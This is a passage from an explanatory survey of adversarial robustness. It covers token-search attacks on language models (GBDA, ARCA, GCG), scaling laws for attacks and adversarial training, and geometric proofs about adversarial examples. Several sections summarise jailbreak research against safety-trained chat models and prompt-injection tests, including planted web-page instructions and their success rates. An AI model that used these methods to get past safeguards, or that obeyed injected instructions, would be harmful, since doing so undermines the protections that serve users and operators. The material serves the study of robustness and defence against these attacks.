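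πᵢⱼ = exp((θᵢⱼ + gᵢⱼ)/T) / Σₖ exp((θᵢₖ + gᵢₖ)/T).

As T approaches zero, each draw puts almost all of its weight on one token, so the optimiser has to find probabilities that work for such draws. If a final text still fails, the attacker draws again.

This works well on ordinary classifiers. GBDA reduced the accuracy of a BERT model that sorts news by topic from 95.1% to 2.5%, and of a GPT-2 model that classifies Yelp reviews from 97.8% to 2.9%. It penalises changes of meaning and awkward wording but does not forbid them, so a human auditor might reject some of these texts. *TEXTGRAD* (Hou, Jia and colleagues, 2022) used probabilities to choose which positions to change as well as which tokens to put there. Its attack succeeded on 93.5% of sentences against a BERT sentiment classifier, compared with 85.7% for GBDA, and took about a third of the time.

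### One token at a time

Coordinate search uses real tokens at every step. It holds all but one token fixed, finds the best token for that position, then moves to the next, cycling through the positions repeatedly. *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (Jones, Dragan and colleagues, 2023) introduces one such method, ARCA. At each position, ARCA ranks the whole vocabulary with a quick estimate, runs the model on the highest-ranked candidates and keeps the one that scores best.

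ARCA also improves the estimate by averaging the gradients at several randomly chosen tokens, so that the slope describes the wider region and not just the point where the current token lies. In the invented example above, the slopes at 0, 0.1 and 3 are 2, 1.8 and −4, and their average is about −0.07. The estimated changes are −0.007 for the near token and −0.2 for the far one. Both estimates are poor, but they now rank the tokens correctly, and the first stage needs only the ranking.

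As a neutral test, Jones and colleagues searched for short prompts that GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would continue with the name of a given US senator. The prompt and the name could not share any tokens. ARCA succeeded in 72% of attempts and AutoPrompt, which uses a single gradient taken at the current token, in 58%. GBDA, whose relaxation had eliminated most of the accuracy of classifiers, succeeded in at most 5%. The prompt had to elicit a specific name from a model that chooses each token from tens of thousands, whereas an untargeted attack on a classifier succeeds with any wrong class out of a handful.

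The failures are harder to interpret, because some targets may have no prompt that works. For this reason, in a related experiment with other target phrases of one to three tokens, Jones and colleagues also calculated success over only the targets that at least one run of some method had reached. On this measure, ARCA averaged 58% for three-token targets. But some of the excluded targets might have had solutions that every method missed.

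### A test with planted solutions

Existing searches had mostly failed on language models trained to behave well in conversation, either because the models were robust or because the searches were weak. To find out which, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, tested the searches on problems with known solutions, where missing a solution would show that the search was weak.

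They built the tests on GPT-2 in four steps:

1. They took a short piece of text from Wikipedia, such as "Barack", to serve as the fixed end of the prompt.
2. They placed a large number of different token strings in front of it, trying every string of a given length or, where there were too many, a random million.
3. They recorded the token that the model produced after each prompt. After "Barack" it is almost always "Obama", but if the preceding text opens a bracket, as in "The first name [", the model may produce a closing bracket.
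4. They kept cases in which the output varied a little, and made the rarest output the target.

About one string in a million produced the target, and the researchers had at least one such string in hand. The search methods had to find any string that worked. Depending on the test, they could set 2, 5, 10 or 20 tokens. The researchers then made the task easier by allowing up to ten times as many:

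| Tokens the search could set | ARCA | GBDA | Brute force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original number | 11.1% | 3.1% | 100% |
| Twice as many | 14.6% | 6.2% | 100% |
| Five times as many | 25.8% | 8.8% | 100% |
| Ten times as many | 30.6% | 9.5% | 100% |

ARCA missed almost nine in ten solvable cases, and still missed more than two thirds with ten times as many tokens. There were many solutions in absolute terms. If one in a million of the 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token strings works, about 10⁸⁸ strings are solutions, and a million random guesses would find at least one about 63% of the time.

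In one respect, the task was harder than the senators test, where the attacker chose the tokens immediately before the output. Here, a fixed piece of text came in between. Carlini and colleagues stress that the methods largely succeeded at their intended tasks. They used only GPT-2 because brute force on larger models would have taken too much computation. The result discredits these searches as measures of robustness, since a model could withstand ARCA in nearly 90% of test cases even though every case has a solution. It does not prove that adversarial text exists for the conversational models.

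The researchers had indirect evidence for that from models that also accept images. Such a model converts a picture into a series of vectors and processes them alongside the embeddings of the text. Pixel values can change gradually, so PGD works all the way from the picture to the written answer. Carlini and colleagues started from images of random noise and tried to make each model begin its answer with a phrase that its training discouraged. They succeeded every time on all four models they tested. The average L2 change ranged from 0.86 on LLaVA to 3.91 on LLaMA Adapter.

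These attacks show that some input vectors make the language model misbehave. But most vectors correspond to no token, so a string of tokens with the same effect may not exist. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that better searches would find such strings.

### Attacks on activations

Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured how much control an attacker gains by directly changing a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes an input. Fort changed them just after the embedding step, which turns each token into a vector of d numbers.

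He took a context of random tokens, let the attacker add anything to the vectors of the first a tokens, and asked for a continuation of t tokens, also chosen at random. Gradient descent then adjusted the vectors for up to 300 steps. The attack counted as a success only if the model produced every target token exactly. Short continuations were easy and long ones impossible, and Fort defined t_max as the length at which half of the attacks succeeded. It grew in proportion to the number of vectors under control:

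t_max = κ × a.

The constant κ (kappa) is the number of output tokens an attacker can dictate by controlling one vector. It was about 120 for Pythia-1.4B, a model with 1.4 billion parameters. In the smallest Pythia model, an attacker could still dictate about 8 tokens per vector with 2,000 random tokens between the attacked vector and the output.

The law extends to

t_max = κ × f × a / n,

where f is the fraction of each vector that the attacker may change and n is the number of different contexts on which the same change must work. Halving f or doubling n therefore has the same effect as halving a. Measurements on Pythia-1.4B agreed with this formula.

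Fort explains the law by counting dimensions. A small image has 3,072 input numbers and ten classes. With so many more dimensions than classes, the regions of different classes can easily border each other near any point, so a short step in the right direction changes the answer. On this view, adversarial examples arise because attackers control far more of the input than they need to determine the output. Language models make this idea testable because an experimenter can vary both the size of the input, a, and the size of the output, t.

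### Bits in and bits out

To compare models, Fort converted both sides into bits. A token from a vocabulary of V carries log₂V bits, which is 15.6 for the Pythia models. A vector of d numbers stored at p bits each carries d × p bits. The number of input bits that an attacker needs for each output bit, which he calls the attack resistance, is

χ = d × p / (κ × log₂V).

For the smallest Pythia model, d is 512 and p is 16, so one vector carries 512 × 16 = 8,192 bits. (The paper once gives the number of possible vectors as 2²⁰⁴⁸, a misprint for 2⁸¹⁹², but its results use the right figure.) One vector controlled 24.2 tokens, or about 378 bits. Dividing 8,192 by 378 gives a resistance of 21.7.

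| Model | Numbers per vector (d) | Tokens dictated per vector (κ) | Input bits per output bit (χ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 24.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 36.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 70.1 | 15.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 128.4 | 16.3 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 104.9 | 25.0 |
| TinyStories-33M | 768 | 27.2 | 28.9 |
| Phi-1.5 | 2,048 | 78.4 | 26.8 |
| Phi-1 | 2,048 | 42.8 | 49.0 |

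Fort describes the resistance as remarkably constant, between about 16 and 25. The Pythia models fit that range, except for one slightly below it, but the other three models all lie above it. Phi-1 and Pythia-1.4B have vectors of the same size and almost the same vocabulary, yet one vector controls three times as many tokens in Pythia-1.4B as in Phi-1. Dimensions therefore explain part of the vulnerability, and something else about the models, perhaps their training, explains a good deal more.

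The count also suggests why tokens are so much weaker than vectors for attacks. On Pythia-70M, Fort replaced the first tokens of a context one at a time, trying the whole vocabulary for each and keeping the best one. He needed about 8 input tokens to control one output token. A vector is therefore about 200 times as powerful as a token, but it also carries about 524 times as many bits (8,192 against 15.6).

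The two attacks are fairly close in strength per bit. The resistance is 8.3 for tokens and 21.7 for vectors, so each bit of a token achieves 2.6 times as much as each bit of a vector. The paper's introduction puts the two within a factor of 2, which slightly understates the difference, although its later discussion gives 2.6. Reducing a 200-fold difference to a 2.6-fold one is a real success for such a crude theory.

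Both figures are uncertain, however. Fort notes that the model probably does not use all 16 bits of each number, and if only about 6 bits mattered, the gap would vanish. The figure for tokens depends on the search. An attacker who controls *a* tokens has only Vᵃ possible inputs, which can produce at most Vᵃ different outputs. That is too few to cover every continuation longer than *a* tokens, so the resistance for arbitrary targets cannot be lower than about 1. The measured value is 8.3, and the experiment cannot show how much of the difference is due to the shortcomings of a greedy search.

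Fort also placed no limit on how much the vectors could change. His law concerns how much an attacker can control. It supports the idea that surplus input dimensions make attacks easier, but does not by itself explain why such small changes to ordinary photographs are enough to cause errors.

### Better searches

Search methods have multiplied since these experiments, and their inventors have usually tested them under different conditions. *TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026) compared 14 of them on four open language models of 8 to 26 billion parameters, with the same cap on computation, and ranked them by how low each drove the loss. HotFlip came last by a clear margin. GBDA and another relaxation were also among the weaker methods, though some other low-ranked methods stopped long before they reached the cap. The top-ranked methods all work with real tokens and check their candidates by running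 the model. The ranking was nearly the same on four models that embed text for search engines, which suggests that it reflects the search problem more than any one use.

The best method uses gradients to propose swaps and had an average rank of about 3 out of 14. A version that replaced the gradient with random numbers averaged about 5, a larger difference than chance would explain, so the first-order estimate does carry useful information about token swaps. But the random version still matched a widely used gradient-based method, which means that much of the power of modern searches comes from testing many real candidates.

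The same tools also have harmless uses. Ben-Tov and Sharif used one to recover a text description from a picture by searching for words whose embedding matched the picture's. An image generator given those words produced a similar picture. Search on safety-trained chat models has also improved greatly since 2023, partly through AI agents that discover new search methods. But comparing search methods only with one another can't show how many adversarial texts the best one still misses. Measuring that would require a planted-solution test on current models, where brute force takes far more compute than it did on GPT-2.

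## Whether larger models, more data or more computation help

Adversarial examples still fool current commercial models, although networks have grown enormously since 2013 and their clean accuracy has risen. If the cause were too few parameters or too little data, adversarial examples should have become rarer as models grew. Growth may have made them harder to find.

To test whether scale helps, researchers compare models that differ in size, data or computation but are otherwise as similar as possible. They measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each a single addition or multiplication. Running a language model on one token takes about two FLOPs per parameter, so a model ten times as large takes about ten times as much computation to run or attack.

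### Size alone

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) turned language models into text classifiers with between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters, then attacked them all in the same way. Most of the models came from Pythia, an open family of models all trained on the same 300 billion tokens. The team trained each classifier on 20,000 examples per task. The tasks included spotting spam, judging whether a film review was positive, and deciding which of two words was longer.

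The main attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), appended ten tokens of gibberish to the text. Like ARCA, it used gradients to shortlist token swaps in each iteration, then kept the one that worked best on the model. Attack success was the share of correctly classified texts that the classifier got wrong after the attack. On film reviews, attack success fell from almost 100% for the smallest model to under 20% for the largest. On spam, however, GCG succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Model size made no clear difference when the task was to compare word lengths. Results for Qwen2.5, a newer model family, also varied by task.

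Clean accuracy was a poor guide to robustness. The smallest and largest Pythia models both classified at least 98% of unaltered emails correctly.

More computation helped the attacker much more reliably. If ρ is the attack success rate and κ the attacker's computation, Howe and colleagues' trend lines have the form

ρ / (1 − ρ) = B × κᵃ,

where B and a depend on the model and task. Suppose that a is 0.5 and that an attack succeeds 2% of the time. A hundred times as much computation raises this to 17%, and another hundredfold increase raises it to 67%. The formula has no ceiling below 100%.

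Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, found no steady benefit from size in reward models, which score a chatbot's answers and guide its training. They attacked models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters from the same series. The 3-billion-parameter model was generally the hardest to fool with small edits. Inserting an unrelated sentence into a good answer raised its score more often in larger models. The largest model therefore isn't always the most robust, though three sizes are too few to establish a trend.

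### Size combined with adversarial training

Howe and colleagues then trained their classifiers on attacked texts. In each round, they attacked 200 training texts, added the results to a pool, and trained on 1,000 texts drawn from the pool and from clean data. On several tasks, attack success fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds. Clean accuracy usually held steady or improved. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computation in total, because each round required more.

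Larger models were also more robust when the attack changed slightly. The models had been trained on attacks that put gibberish at the end of the text. When the attacker placed it 90% of the way through instead, large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. No model size reliably resisted gibberish at the start.

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, used data from these training runs to measure how the cost of defence grows with size, and registered the method before examining any outcome. The cost covers both generating the attacked texts and training on them, until a 128-iteration GCG attack succeeds on 10% of texts or fewer. On spam, across eight sizes from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, it followed

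defence computation ∝ N^0.60,

where N is the number of parameters. The 95% interval for the exponent runs from 0.42 to 0.78. A model ten times as large therefore needs about four times as much defence computation. Pythia's original training cost grows in direct proportion to N, so defence fell from about 0.3% of that cost at the smallest size to 0.03% at the largest.

The exponent was 0.35 for film reviews, 0.40 for a task that compared passwords, and 0.49 for word lengths, though the last estimate was too uncertain to be clearly below 1.

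These exponents may be too low. Howe and colleagues trained the smallest model for 60 rounds and the largest for only 5, and strengthened the training attack gradually over each run. Small models therefore took longer to reach strong attacks, which probably inflated the estimates of how much computation they need. The four smallest sizes shared one schedule, but the interval for the exponent fitted to those sizes alone runs from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether the original exponents are too low.

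The type of training also mattered more than model size. When the training texts contained random gibberish instead of gibberish generated by GCG, models of every size missed the 10% target.

### Comparing the two bills

An attacker can respond to a better defence by searching for longer. Howe and colleagues plotted the computation needed to reach a 2% success rate against the computation spent on adversarial training. For each model size, the relationship was roughly

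attack computation = c × (defence computation)ˢ,

with s below 1. Doubling the defence therefore less than doubled the cost of an attack. The constant c tended to rise with model size.

The table shows what this means for two invented models. Both have s = 0.8, and c is 1 for the smaller and 4 for the larger:

| Defence computation | Attack computation, smaller model | Attack computation, larger model |
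|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 32 | 16 | 64 |
| 1,024 | 256 | 1,024 |

With the smaller model, the attacker and defender start out using equal computation, but by the last row the attacker needs only a quarter as much as the defender. Moving to the larger model makes the two equal again. If the defender then keeps adding computation without enlarging the model, the attacker pulls ahead again. Howe and colleagues conclude that attackers had the advantage at every size they tested, but that defenders could gain it in the long run if larger models keep shifting the curves in their favor.

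Canale's exponent allows a rough estimate of that shift. The largest model in the spam analysis has about 340 times as many parameters as the smallest, so 128 iterations of GCG take about 340 times as much compute. The defence that limits the attack to 10% success takes only about 33 times as much. If the exponent is right, the ratio of attack compute to defence compute therefore rises about tenfold over that range, which favours the defender.

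The defender also trains the model once, while the attacker needs more computation for each new text. On Pythia spam classifiers, an attack using a millionth of the model's original training computation succeeded about half the time. Adversarial training with a hundred-thousandth of that computation cut the attack's success rate to under 10%. The defence used as much computation as ten such attacks, which is little for a filter that faces thousands of spammers. The result is less reassuring where a single successful attack would do serious harm.

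### Dearer attacks and impossible ones

Adversarial training can force an attacker to search longer without removing any adversarial examples, and those that remain still lower robust accuracy. A defence makes attacks impossible, however much computation the attacker uses, only if no permitted change to an input causes an error.

Increasing the computation an attack requires can still be enough in practice. Encryption relies on this, since each extra bit in a key doubles the work of trying every key and adds almost no work for the defender. With s below 1, adversarial training gives the defender no such advantage.

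Tamber and colleagues found that training can make retrievers, models that find passages matching a search query, harder to attack without stopping most attacks. They edited irrelevant passages until the retriever ranked them first. Training on simple misspellings and word swaps raised the average number of edits needed from 63 to 161, but the attack still succeeded on 94.8% of passages within 512 edits, compared with 99.7% before. With a smaller search budget, this kind of training looked much more effective than it was.

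Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, priced attacks on chat models in teraFLOPs, or trillions of FLOPs. The attacker tried to get a model to comply with requests that safety training teaches models to refuse, and could write any prompt that worked. One attack was GCG. Another, much simpler, tried ready-made ways of disguising the request. The table gives results for three sizes of Qwen2.5:

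| Parameters | GCG, cost of 50% success | Templates, cost of 50% success | GCG, success in ten steps | Templates, success in ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.0 | 8.2 | 99% | 99% |
| 3 billion | 173.7 | 13.4 | 81% | 98% |
| 7 billion | 399.7 | 22.8 | 73% | 94% |

The cost of GCG rose twentyfold and that of the templates 2.8-fold, but these ratios overstate the difference in resistance. The largest model costs about 14 times as much to run as the smallest, which explains most of the rise for GCG. The template cost includes a separate model that judges each answer, and the judge's cost doesn't depend on the target's size. Success rates avoid both problems and still favour the templates, whose rate fell by only 5 percentage points, while GCG's fell by 26.

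An attacker will normally choose the working method that needs the least computation, so attacking the largest model takes at most 22.8 teraFLOPs. Transfer can also reduce the computation GCG needs. Gibberish optimised on the 0.5-billion-parameter model worked on a different model with 8 billion parameters, though for only 15% of requests, and further optimisation did not help.

Ehghaghi and colleagues list an attack's price as infinite when the attack fails to reach 50% success within ten steps. GCG has an infinite price on one Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, but an attack in which a second language model rewrites the prompt succeeded on 98% of requests to that same model. An infinite price for one attack therefore does not show that the model resists others.

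### Size and data in image models

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 published image models, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. With P for the number of parameters, their best fit was

attack success (%) = 141.18 − 13.39 × log₁₀ P.

Each tenfold increase in model size is associated with a drop of about 13 percentage points in the rate. The formula gives 42% for ResNet-50, which has 25.6 million parameters, and 20% for DINOv2-G, which has 1.14 billion. DINOv2-G's measured rate was 10.3%, the lowest of all, so size alone leaves much of the variation unexplained.

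In a separate fit, a tenfold increase in training data was associated with a fall of 3.2 points. But the larger models had usually been trained on more images. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted model size and data together, the effect of tenfold more data shrank to 0.5 points, while the effect of size stayed at 12.5 points.

Zimmerli and colleagues' attack success rate is an average over random shifts in colour and brightness, two kinds of geometric mask, manipulated objects, common corruptions and artistic renderings. None of these tests searched for the worst change to each picture, so they are much weaker than PGD, just as random noise was much weaker than Szegedy and colleagues' deliberate changes. A larger model may therefore do much better on these tests and no better under PGD. Zimmerli and colleagues leave gradient-based attacks to future work, and the scaling laws based on worst-case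 attacks come mainly from adversarially trained classifiers.

The fit is also observational, because the team used models that others had built. If laboratories give their largest models the cleanest data, some of the apparent benefit of size will come from the data. The equation accounts for the number of images but not their quality. DINOv2-G learned from 142 million carefully selected images and slightly outperformed models trained on about 155 times as many. Comparing the four DINOv2 models is fairer because they share a dataset, and among them robustness improved with size. Theory gives one reason to expect size to help, since fitting noisy data smoothly takes many more parameters than merely fitting it, but even a clean trend could have other causes.

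Extending a fitted line beyond the data is even riskier. Zimmerli and colleagues' formula reaches zero at about 35 billion parameters and then turns negative, so the true curve must bend somewhere. Canale proves that if a total cost is the sum of several power laws with different exponents, a fit to small models underestimates the cost for large ones.

Suppose that defending a model of relative size N costs

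100 × N^0.5 + N^1.5.

Between N = 1 and N = 10, the cost rises from 101 to 348, which looks like a power law with an exponent of 0.54. That law predicts a cost of about 14,200 at N = 10,000. The true cost is 1,010,000, or 71 times as much, because the second term was too small to notice between N = 1 and N = 10. Canale's spam data may have a similar upward bend, but it was not statistically significant.

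### Computation while answering

Some language models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and operators can let them reason for longer. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested longer reasoning as a defence on two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. In one test, the model received an arithmetic problem and an instruction to ignore the text between two markers. The attacker wrote that text and tried to make the model answer 42 or give the right answer plus one. In another, the model looked up a fact on a web page that contained planted instructions.

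Attack success fell towards zero in many of these tests as reasoning time grew, without adversarial training. This happened even when the attacker optimised embeddings directly instead of choosing real tokens. The main exception was requests for harmful information. The rules on these requests leave room for interpretation, and more reasoning did not stop attackers from finding wording that the rules did not clearly forbid.

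Extra computation also helped little against altered images. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) note in *Get Rich or Die Scaling* that on images perturbed to fool other models, the attack success rate against a version of o1 with vision fell only from 46% to 39% at the highest reasoning level shown. They argue that extra computation helps mainly when a model can already make sense of the attacked input. If the image encoder represents a ball as something else, the model has little correct information to reason about.

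To test this, they compared three related image-reading models with different amounts of adversarial training. Each prompt asked for the shape of an object, or its colour or texture, while PGD altered the picture to force a wrong answer. The researchers added computation by putting a true description of the object in the prompt and repeating it. The table gives the average number of PGD steps needed at a budget of 64/255:

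| Model | Adversarial training | No description | Description repeated five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | None | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | Image encoder only, at 2/255 | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | Throughout, at 8/255 | 25.4 | 63.2 |

When the models used extra computation, the attack needed 38 more steps to fool the most robust one and one more step to fool the least robust. It still usually succeeded within 100 steps. The attack was also allowed to change images by eight times the usual limit for small colour images. To fool the most robust model about a football, PGD had to make the ball look more like a cube, which might mislead a person too.

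McDonald and colleagues also used 200 photographs that other researchers had perturbed on substitute models. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy from 38% to 44.5% on the model without adversarial training, and from 62% to 73% on the most robust one. Those gains amount to 13 and 22 more correct answers, a difference that chance could produce. Their test of a 20-billion-parameter reasoning model is more convincing because it changed only one thing, the training of the image encoder. Longer reasoning significantly improved accuracy on the attacked pictures only after the encoder had adversarial training. Greater size did not replace that training, since reasoning brought no significant gain on attacked pictures to models with 72 and 90 billion parameters.

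Extra reasoning also raises the operator's computing costs on every query, including harmless ones, and it can reduce robustness. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that smaller open models also gain robustness from longer reasoning, but only while the reasoning stays hidden. When an attacker could read the intermediate steps, more computation consistently made the models less robust. One possible reason is that longer reasoning has more chances to reveal something the model should withhold. If each step had a 0.1% chance of doing so, 100 steps would reveal it about 10% of the time and 1,000 steps about 63%.

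## Proofs from geometry

Larger models and more data have not eliminated adversarial examples, and several mathematical arguments suggest that they may not be able to. A small colour image is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, and with so many dimensions, almost every point may lie close to one that the classifier gets wrong. Some of the proofs cover every possible classifier and others cover only certain kinds, but all rest on assumptions about the images or the networks.

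### Small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues gave the simplest argument. A linear classifier's score is a weighted sum of its inputs. With n inputs and weights of typical size m, an attacker who changes every input by ε, each in the direction that its weight favours, shifts the score by

ε × m × n.

With 3,072 inputs and a budget of 8/255, the shift is about 96m. If the changes have random signs, they mostly cancel, and the typical shift is ε × m × √n, or about 1.7m. Deliberate changes therefore produce a shift about 55 times as large as random changes of the same size.

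Deep networks are nonlinear, but designers build them from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved a digit image along the gradient-sign direction, the class scores changed in nearly straight lines, and the wrong answers persisted over a wide range of step sizes. This is evidence against Szegedy and colleagues' comparison with the rational numbers, which would put adversarial examples at isolated points. Linearity could also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since networks trained on the same task may learn similar weights. When a deep network and a linear classifier both misclassified an altered digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time.

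Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the unaltered picture's score is also a sum of n terms. If pixels and weights keep the same typical values as n grows, that score also grows in proportion to n, so the attack's shift stays the same size relative to it.

Two linear classifiers learned to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, one using images of 28 by 28 pixels and the other using the same images enlarged to 200 by 200. Both got 2.7% of images wrong. Fooling them on 99% of test images took an L2 change of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. The root-mean-square change per pixel was about 0.16 in both cases, although the large images have 51 times as many pixels.

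Tanay and Griffin also built a dataset on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Each image has 10,000 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier ignored the left half and weighted the right half evenly, so an attacker can change its answer only by turning the right half past mid-grey, at which point a person would also see the other class. So linearity and high dimension together are not enough to produce adversarial examples. They explain why deliberate changes affect a classifier's output so much more than noise does, but not why networks have such small margins.

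### Tilted boundaries

Tanay and Griffin base their own explanation on the fact that pictures vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. A class boundary can lean steeply along a direction of low variation and still classify ordinary pictures correctly, because they barely differ in that direction, but leaning brings the boundary much closer to them.

In one example, the data have a variance of 1 along the main axis and one millionth along another. The boundary starts 9 degrees from perpendicular to the main axis and tilts until it is 81 degrees from perpendicular. This changes the predicted class of only 0.2% of points. But for a point on the main axis, one unit from where the boundary crosses that axis, the tilt cuts the distance to the boundary from 0.99 to 0.16. An attacker then needs less than a sixth of the original change to move that point across the boundary.

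The proof covers linear classifiers only. It shows that an accurate classifier can be tilted, but not that training will tilt it. In Tanay and Griffin's experiments, training produced strong tilt when there was little regularisation to discourage the classifier from fitting every detail of its training data. Some tilt also improves accuracy, because a direction of low variation can carry real information about the class. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training works by removing tilt.

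### Concentration of measure

The other geometric arguments mostly rely on concentration of measure. In many high-dimensional spaces, nearly every point lies close to any region that isn't very small.

Take the southern hemisphere of an ordinary globe and add every place within a tenth of the Earth's radius of it, about 640 kilometres. This still leaves out 45% of the surface. On a sphere in n dimensions, a step of ε times the radius leaves out at most

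√(π/8) × e^(−(n − 1)ε²/2)

of the surface, a bound that Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) use in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* For 3,072 dimensions and a tenth of the radius, this is about 1.3 points in ten million.

On a sphere of radius 1, the squares of a point's 3,072 coordinates must add up to 1. A typical coordinate is therefore only about 1/√3,072, or 0.018. Height above the equator is one of these coordinates, so a height of 0.1 is more than five times the typical value, and almost no points reach it.

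The isoperimetric inequality extends the bound to regions of any shape, because it shows that of all regions covering half the sphere, the hemisphere leaves the most points far away. So if a classifier gives some label to at most half of the sphere, almost every point either has a different label or lies within 0.1 of a point that does.

### Classifiers that make errors

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied adversarial examples in an artificial task. Each input was a random point on one of two spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and a network had to tell which sphere the point was on. After training on 50 million points, the network made no errors on 20 million new ones. But projected gradient descent (PGD), restricted to points on the inner sphere, still found errors at an average distance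 of 0.18 from the starting point. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

They then proved a limit. If a classifier gets a share μ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance to the nearest error is at most roughly

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n,

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. An error rate of 1% in 500 dimensions gives a distance of about 0.10. To double that distance, the error rate must fall to about two in a million. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, and wherever they could measure the error rate, the distance was close to this limit.

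The theorem covers every classifier that makes errors on this dataset. A perfect classifier, which would have no adversarial examples there, is possible because the length of the input determines its class. A suitably simple network learned a perfect solution from unlimited training data. When trained on only a million points, it still made no errors on 20 million new ones, but more than half of its 500 learned coefficients had values that allow errors somewhere on the spheres.

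Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) extended the argument to every distribution with strong enough concentration, including points spread evenly through a cube. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, point out that this theorem also covers only classifiers that make errors on unaltered inputs.

Geometry limits robustness less for real images than for the spheres. Gilmer and colleagues defined a hypothetical error region containing 1% of MNIST digits, along the direction in which the digits vary most. The average distance from a digit to this region was 6.59. For a real convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance to an error was 1.3, so geometry would allow about five times as much robustness at a similar error rate. Another hypothetical region, along a direction of low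 variation, contained only 0.01% of the digits but was on average 0.084 away, which fits Tanay and Griffin's account. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, concludes that the sphere result probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

### Errors under noise

Nobody knows exactly how natural images are distributed, but random noise has a known distribution. According to *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020), Ford and colleagues (2019) used this to argue that adversarial examples are a natural consequence of the errors classifiers make on noisy images.

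Suppose that someone adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every value in a picture, and that the classifier then errs with probability μ. If the boundary near the picture is flat, its distance from the picture is

σ × Φ⁻¹(1 − μ).

If noise with σ = 0.1 produces an error rate of 1%, a flat boundary is 0.23 away from the clean picture. The noise has a typical length of 0.1 × √3,072, or 5.5, about 24 times that distance. If the boundary is curved, the isoperimetric inequality still guarantees that at least half of the noisy pictures lie within 0.23 of an error. This holds for every classifier with the same error rate under noise, but it doesn't limit how far the clean picture is from an error. It also doesn't explain why the classifier errs under noise.

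The same geometry explains why tests with random noise miss nearby errors. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, considered a flat boundary at distance ε and a random change of length up to δ. The change crosses the boundary with probability at most

½ × (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2).

With 3,072 inputs and changes up to ten times as long as necessary, this is about one in ten million.

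Sutton and colleagues then trained networks to tell pairs of CIFAR-10 classes apart. A gradient attack fooled the networks on about 90% of test images. For each of these images, the researchers tried 2,000 random changes up to five times as large as the successful attack, and at least one worked on 2.6% of the images. With changes up to ten times as large, the figure was 41%. The formula gives an upper limit of about 0.02% for 2,000 tries at that size. The real boundaries must therefore curve towards the images, or else the attack missed smaller changes that would have worked. Training on noisy images reduced accuracy a good deal without making the networks much less vulnerable.

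### Every classifier

Two further theorems apply even to classifiers that make no errors on unaltered pictures. Shafahi and colleagues treated each picture as a point in a cube whose sides run from 0 to 1. Take any class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube. A random picture from that class is either misclassified or has an adversarial example within an L2 distance of ε, with probability at least

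1 − U × e^(−πε²) / (2πε).

(The published theorem has a misprint in the exponent, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues correct using its proof.) U is the density of the class at its densest point, divided by the density it would have if spread evenly over the cube. If the class fills the cube evenly, U is 1, and at the usual L2 budget of 0.5 the formula gives 85%.

The result depends heavily on U. Suppose that each value in a small colour image stayed within a fixed 99.9% of its range across a whole class. The class would fill less than 5% of the cube, U would be at least 21, and the formula would give a negative number, so it would guarantee nothing.

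Shafahi and colleagues also proved that more pixels need not make a problem harder. Replacing each pixel in MNIST with a square block of identical pixels leaves the best achievable robustness per pixel unchanged. Ordinary networks became more vulnerable on the enlarged digits, but adversarially trained ones behaved as the theorem predicts, so the extra vulnerability came from training. CIFAR-10 networks were far more vulnerable than networks for MNIST digits enlarged to almost the same number of inputs. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of CIFAR-10 images. They conclude that asking whether adversarial examples are inevitable makes little sense without specifying the data, the budget and the norm.

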